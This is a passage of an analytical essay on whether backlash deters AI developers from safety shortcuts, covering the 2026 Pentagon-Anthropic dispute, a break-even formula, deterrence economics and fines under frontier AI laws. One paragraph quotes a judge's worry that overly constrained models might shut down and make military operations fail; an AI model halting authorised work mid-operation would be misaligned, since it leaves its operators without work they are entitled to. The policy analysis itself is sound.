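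Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculated that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident. The accident did not necessarily cause the other 60 percent, because the problems behind the earlier cancellations had not gone away. By 1983 utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 reactors, nearly 45 percent of the capacity they had ever ordered.

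The accident better explains delays at plants already under construction. Jonathan Koomey's yearly data in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* suggest that construction slowed around 1980 and completions picked up again in the mid-1980s. Federal regulators issued no new operating licences for about a year after the accident, so utilities that had done nothing wrong had to wait too. The data also show no construction permits after 1979, but orders were so low that few utilities would have applied anyway.

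Other utilities lost time because of one operator's failure, but the plant's owner lost far more. Its other reactor at the site was undamaged but stayed shut until October 1985, more than six years after the accident.

In December 1979 the industry also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants to help prevent another accident. When backlash falls on everyone, careful companies have a reason to watch careless ones, much like the teams that penalise reckless rivals in Han and colleagues' model.

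### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In 2026 the American government severely penalized Anthropic for keeping a safety limit. The Defense Department had been using the company's models under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department asked for the right to use the models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that the technology was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate AI surveillance. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the evening of 27 February to agree to the department's terms.

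Anthropic refused, and that day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might enable spying or sabotage, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026).

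Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's whole written justification was a four-page memorandum, and it conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but found the wider penalties "illegal and baseless".

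The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation in April, then upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and make military operations fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from Defense Department work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

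On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The dispute is mainly about whether the government was punishing caution. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the Washington case, argues that a supplier embedded in military systems cannot keep a "private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI). That is a reasonable ground for ending a contract, but it does not explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth's original order required.

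The cost to Anthropic is uncertain. Reuters reports that the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In the San Francisco case, however, Anthropic feared losing "multiple billions" in 2026 if all the measures stayed in force, and Judge Lin suspended most of them within a month. The documented losses are smaller. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue that February.

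The dispute does not appear to have delayed Anthropic's models, and by August the government was discussing how to work with the company on Mythos. As with the service blocks, the penalized developer lost sales to a rival. But this time the developer had refused to relax a safeguard, and the rival had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

### Protection for fast developers

The federal government has also tried to protect developers from state regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. He also asked for a federal law to override state rules, except those on child safety.

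An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress had not passed a general override by early December 2026. If Congress passes one, the exception for child safety could leave the companion chatbot laws in force. The states' suits against OpenAI rest largely on general consumer protection law, so they might also survive, depending on the override's wording. An override would apply to every developer, but it would most benefit those that the state laws would otherwise penalize.

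The US government has intervened for one company in Europe, as it did in the suit over xAI's gas turbines. On 24 September 2026 the Justice Department announced its support for X's challenge to the €120 million fine, which concerned transparency, not Grok. Brett Shumate, head of the department's civil division, accused the European Commission of "regulatory overreach", according to Cook and Chan. The Commission replied that it had a solid case and would defend it.

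The judges may give the American argument little weight, and the fine is less than two days of capital spending by SpaceX's AI segment. The argument could have a larger effect on the Commission's unfinished investigation of Grok. If American pressure makes European officials more cautious about fining X, the company will have avoided a cost that only it would have paid.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* examines the reasoning behind such protection, which it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters have to believe that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules cause delays large enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first makes a country safer despite the new dangers. The second belief fits poorly with the effects of rules so far. OpenAI met Italy's main conditions in 17 days, and the companion chatbot laws require little more than notices and procedures.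 If rules delay developers so little, removing them cannot save much time.

### Does care earn anything back?

Careful developers might recover their costs by earning customers' trust or influencing the rules. The evidence for both is thin.

Claude became the most downloaded free app on Apple's US App Store the day after the Pentagon announced its penalties. By April 2026 Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $30 billion a year, more than double the February figure. Some people probably chose Claude because they approved of the company's stand, but the dispute also gave it free publicity. Much of the revenue comes from businesses that pay for help with programming, so the growth may owe more to the quality of the models than to Anthropic's limits on their use.

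A developer's reputation for care is worth less when its customers can buy from someone less demanding. The Defense Department, Anthropic's most powerful customer, had given it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in the February meeting. But this trust did not protect Anthropic. Hegseth also said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

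Influence over the rules could be more valuable, because a careful company gains if the law requires what it already does. For example, California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic, which already had such a plan, endorsed the bill. But OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had also published plans by then, so the requirement gave Anthropic hardly any advantage over them.

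## How large must a backlash be to cancel the speed gain?

A safety shortcut makes a developer faster on average if the time it saves is greater than the delay it risks, weighted by how likely that delay is. Five quantities go into the comparison:

- *g* is the speed gain, in months.
- *p* is the chance that the shortcut provokes a backlash.
- *d* is how many months the backlash disrupts the developer.
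- *s* is the share of that disruption that falls on frontier development, from 0 to 1.
- *r* is how many months of frontier development rivals lose to the same backlash.

### The break-even formula

Multiplying *s* by *d* gives the developer's own delay in frontier development, and subtracting *r* gives the relative delay. The developer suffers this delay only if the backlash happens, so on average:

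expected net gain = *g* − *p* × (*s* × *d* − *r*)

Setting the net gain to zero and solving for *p* gives the break-even probability:

break-even probability = *g* ÷ (*s* × *d* − *r*)

If the real chance of backlash is higher than this figure, the shortcut loses more time than it saves on average. If the relative delay is shorter than the speed gain, the formula gives a figure above 100 percent, so even a developer certain to face the backlash would still gain time on its rivals. If the backlash delays rivals more than the developer, it adds to the developer's lead.

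*p* should be the extra chance of backlash that the shortcut creates. If a careful developer would face a 10 percent chance of the same halt and a careless one 20 percent, *p* is the difference, 10 percentage points.

Two invented examples show how much the answer can vary. In the first, a shortcut saves three months but risks a 24-month halt of the developer's whole programme, while rivals lose no time. The shortcut breaks even if the probability of the halt is 3 ÷ 24, or 12.5 percent.

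In the second example, the shortcut also saves three months, but the backlash is a one-month service block that affects a tenth of frontier development. That delays development by 0.1 months, or about three days. Even if the block were certain, the developer would still be 2.9 months ahead. Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT was close to this example, and it probably affected less than a tenth of OpenAI's development.

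The halts in transport fall between the two. Uber saved at most about five months by putting one employee in each test car and then lost nine to the halt, so its break-even probability was 56 percent. Boeing saved up to six months on its flight software and lost 20, so its break-even probability was 30 percent. Both companies lost time overall, but if they had put the chance of such a halt at one in ten beforehand, the formula would have given an expected time saving from the shortcut.

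### Which numbers matter most?

The table keeps the 24-month halt of the whole programme and varies the other two numbers.

| Months rivals lose | Shortcut saves 1 month | Shortcut saves 3 months | Shortcut saves 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 12 | 8% | 25% | 50% |
| 18 | 17% | 50% | 100% |
| 21 | 33% | 100% | No probability is enough |

The break-even probability rises in proportion to the time saved, so small shortcuts are the easiest to deter. A developer that saves one week by skipping a test, and risks a 24-month halt, loses time on average if the test would have lowered the chance of the halt by one percentage point. Skipping quick tests can therefore cause a net delay even where long halts are rare.

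Rivals' losses matter most when they are close to the developer's own. If the developer loses 24 months and rivals lose 12, the break-even probability is double what it would be if rivals lost no time. It doubles again if rivals lose 18 months.

The share of the disruption that reaches frontier development matters just as much. If a 24-month backlash affects only a tenth of development, it delays the developer by 2.4 months, less than the three it saved. A two-year ban on sales could therefore be very expensive and still not cancel the speed gain.

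However, a developer that is losing the race may not care about its average position. Suppose it is two months behind, only first place matters to it, and it has no safe way to catch up. A shortcut that saves three months but has a 50 percent chance of causing a 24-month halt delays the developer by nine months on average, but raises its chance of winning from zero to 50 percent. This may partly explain why players who lagged in the race experiment described earlier chose the unsafe option more readily.

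### Backlash that arrives too late

The formula gives a month lost two years from now the same weight as a month gained now. That is wrong if the race ends at some point, for example when one model is so capable that nobody can catch its owner, because a penalty that arrives after that point cannot change who wins.

Suppose the race ends 26 months after the shortcut, and the 24-month halt begins in month 20. Only six months of the halt fall within the race, so the break-even probability rises from 12.5 to 50 percent. If the halt begins in month 24, only two months of it count, and even a certain halt would not cancel the three-month gain.

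Officials have moved fastest when they already had the power to stop a product. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the collision, and the US government forced Fable 5 offline three days after its release. Courts and investigators can take years, as they did with X and Meta.

It is unclear whether the AI race has an end, but Anthropic's plans suggest that the company considers the near future unusually important. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that in November 2026 the company amended the filing for its planned share sale to say that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the original filing, interprets the company's core plan as using AI to improve AI, and reports that the company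 expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

If AI speeds up AI research, a three-month lead could grow by itself, and a halt would have to come within months to cancel it. If rivals can instead keep copying the leader, there may never be a winner, and a late penalty would set a developer back almost as much as an early one.

### Turning a fine into months

Dividing a fine by what a developer spends each month on computing and research gives a rough equivalent in time. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $3.3 billion a month, so a $1 billion fine equals about nine days of that spending.

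A fine that was certain to come would have to be about $10 billion to cancel a three-month gain. If the fine had a 25 percent chance of being imposed, it would have to be $40 billion, and if it had a 10 percent chance, $100 billion.

These figures could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's computing bill includes the cost of answering customers' requests. If only half of the bill went to research, the same fine would pay for twice as much research time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how the company divides its computing power, which should help outsiders make a better estimate. Adding researchers' salaries to the monthly total would shorten the equivalent time a little.

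More importantly, a fine delays research only if the developer pays it by cutting research. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $62.5 billion before expenses. The company could probably pay a $10 billion fine without giving up any chips. So for a company this rich, *s* is close to zero for any fine that regulators have imposed on an AI developer so far.

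As a developer's spending grows, a fixed sum also equals fewer days of that spending. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $1.5 billion a month, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its $1.5 billion settlement with authors equalled a month of spending at that rate, and two weeks of spending a quarter later.

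Josh You estimates that this spending grows fourfold each year. If that continued for three years, monthly spending would be 64 times as large, and a fine equal to three months of spending today would equal less than a day and a half of it. Growth may well slow, but a fixed penalty that a court takes three years to set would still fall on a much larger company than the one it was meant for.

### What the economics of deterrence adds

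The break-even formula is a simple case of an older theory. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more benefit from it than from using their time and resources in another way. In his model, an offender gains income *Y* and, with probability *p*, receives a punishment worth *f* in money. The expected benefit is:

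*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

*U* is how much the offender values a given income. For someone who cares only about the average result, Becker's formula simplifies to *Y* − *p* × *f*, which has the same form as the break-even formula. Becker converted prison sentences into money by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value of lost freedom, whereas everything in the break-even formula is in months.

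Doubling the probability of a punishment should affect someone who cares only about the average outcome as much as doubling its size. According to Becker, people who dislike risk respond more to the size of a punishment, and people who like risk respond more to its probability. He cited two studies of serious crimes in the United States that found the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. In his theory, this implies that the offenders liked risk.

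A developer that is behind in a race may act like someone who likes risk. The developer in the earlier example is two months behind and can save three by taking the shortcut. A 50 percent chance of a 24-month halt leaves it an even chance of winning, so it may take the shortcut. A certain delay of two months would leave it one month behind, so the shortcut would no longer help it win. The certain delay is a sixth of the gamble's 12-month average delay, but it deters this developer better.

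This is a problem for a low-cost form of enforcement that Becker's model supports when offenders are neutral about risk. Because catching people costs money, society loses least in that case by catching very few offenders and punishing them very severely. For AI, that would mean little routine inspection and an enormous penalty after a disaster, which would deter a comfortable leader better than a desperate follower.

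Becker also pointed out that society loses almost nothing when someone is fined, since somebody else receives the money, while prison harms society as well as the prisoner. Halting a developer is like prison in this respect, because its customers lose the product and its chips may stand idle. So officials have a good reason to prefer fines, even though halts delay developers more.

A very large penalty also fails if the company cannot pay it, as Trout warned. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out that under strict liability, where the injurer pays regardless of fault, people and companies with very few assets take no care, and those with more assets take more care.

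The result can be better under a negligence rule, where an injurer pays only if it took too little care. Suppose a developer has $150 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm (these figures and those that follow are invented). Precautions costing $1 billion would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm to society by $5 billion.

Under strict liability, the precautions would lower the developer's expected damages by only $0.75 billion, so it would skip them. It would pay for them under negligence, because taking them would free it from liability and save it $1.5 billion. A negligence rule can therefore lead companies that could cause a catastrophe to take more care, provided that courts can tell how much care was enough. Courts may struggle to do this for AI because safety is so hard to measure. Representative Trahan's draft bill avoids this difficulty by using strict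 liability, but it gives up the stronger incentive.

Shavell's problem doesn't apply to Anthropic in ordinary lawsuits, because it has the reserves to pay for dozens of settlements like the one with the authors. The problem remains for catastrophes and for small companies such as Character.AI.

One remedy is to require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) showed that compulsory insurance encourages care if insurers can observe how careful a company is, but weakens the incentive to take care if they cannot. Either requirement could also shut out companies with few assets whose work would have been worthwhile.

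Two studies of delayed punishment do not clearly support economists' usual assumption that people give less weight to a later penalty. In *Integrating Celerity, Impulsivity, and Extralegal Sanction Threats into a Model of General Deterrence* (2001), Nagin and Pogarsky asked students about a drink-driving scenario. A higher chance of punishment deterred the students, but delaying the loss of their licence had no clear effect. In *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (2021), an experiment by Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues, punishment deterred people best when it came either immediately or after the longest delay, apparently because waiting for a punishment can itself be unpleasant.

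This probably doesn't apply well to companies. An executive may dread an investigation too, but a developer whose spending quadruples each year gains from postponing a fixed fine, regardless of how its executives feel. The developer may also expect to have won the race by the time the fine is due.

### Penalties in frontier safety law

Three laws now impose safety duties specifically on developers of the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act requires them to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety plans, in addition to the publishing and reporting duties mentioned earlier. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

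The table compares the maximum fines with Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026. The EU fine is based on 2026 revenue of about $50 billion, which is the total if fourth-quarter revenue matches the third quarter's $17 billion.

| Law | Penalties available from | Maximum fine | Equivalent in Anthropic's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2026 | 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 14 days |
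| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 13 to 40 minutes |

None of these fines comes close to cancelling a three-month gain. A fine that was certain to be imposed would have to be $10 billion, which is between six and seven times the European maximum and about a fifth of Anthropic's annual revenue. California would have to find about 10,000 violations to reach that amount. New York's legislature first passed maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, before Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down, but even $30 million would have cancelled less than seven hours of the gain.

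The result is similar for OpenAI. By August 2026, its revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Three percent of $40 billion is $1.2 billion, which is less than four days of OpenAI's average planned computing spending up to 2030.

The AI Act also lets the European Commission restrict a model or order its developer to withdraw it from the EU market. That would cost far more than the fine, but mostly in lost sales.

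SB 53 is also limited as a penalty for shortcuts because much of what it enforces is the developer's own published plan. A company that promises less has less to violate. For example, a developer could skip a useful test without breaking its plan if the plan didn't include that test.

Enforcement has barely begun. Neither California nor the Commission appears to have fined a developer under these rules by early December 2026, and New York cannot do so until next year. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its safety plan required. OpenAI replied that the plan required those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. Even if California had agreed with the accusation, the maximum fine for one violation would have been trivial for OpenAI.

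The reporting duties may matter more than the fines. An official who learns of an incident within days can use other powers, such as a lawsuit or export controls, before the developer moves on to its next model. In the formula, these laws add almost nothing to *d*, but they could raise *p* and make the backlash come sooner.

### Do developers act as if they expect backlash?

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the risks to investors, so their filings are one place to look for evidence of backlash risk. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing for its own share sale. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the section covers the dispute with the Defense Department, the chief executive's reputation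 and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

The length of the risk list alone is weak evidence that Anthropic expects backlash. Investors can sue a company over a risk it left out but would struggle to sue over one it included, so lawyers have a strong reason to list every risk they can think of.

*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". This is a realistic concern after the company's experience with the Pentagon, and it means that even a careful developer cannot assume it faces no risk of backlash. If caution provokes some officials about as often as carelessness provokes others, a shortcut adds almost no risk of backlash, so the threat of backlash does almost nothing to deter it.

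SpaceX's warning to investors about the Grok inquiries fits the original claim better, but the company sped up its computing build-out all the same.

Insurers have less reason to exaggerate, because they lose business when they refuse to cover a risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions suggest that insurers take the possibility of large claims seriously, though they mostly affect businesses that use AI and may show only that insurers cannot yet estimate the losses.

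Developers have also had trouble getting insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though another source said the amount was much lower. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. By Shavell's reasoning, a lack of insurance should make developers more careful, at least about harms they could afford, because they will pay for those harms themselves. It also means no insurer can inspect their work and charge them less for doing it well.

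Changes to launch plans are the most direct evidence. Google (with Bard), Meta (with its image-reading models) and OpenAI (with erotica) all gave up sales partly because of what regulators or courts might do. But none of the three is known to have postponed training a model for that reason.

Anthropic's long-term contracts also suggest that it considers a two-year halt unlikely. Rijo reports that by early November 2026, the company had committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A company that thought such a halt likely would hesitate to commit that much, since it would have to keep paying while its own work was stopped. But it could perhaps rent the unused capacity to others, so the contracts do not prove that Anthropic ignores the risk.

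Anthropic's position on slowing down also fits the formula, in which a developer loses nothing from a delay that its rivals share equally. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.
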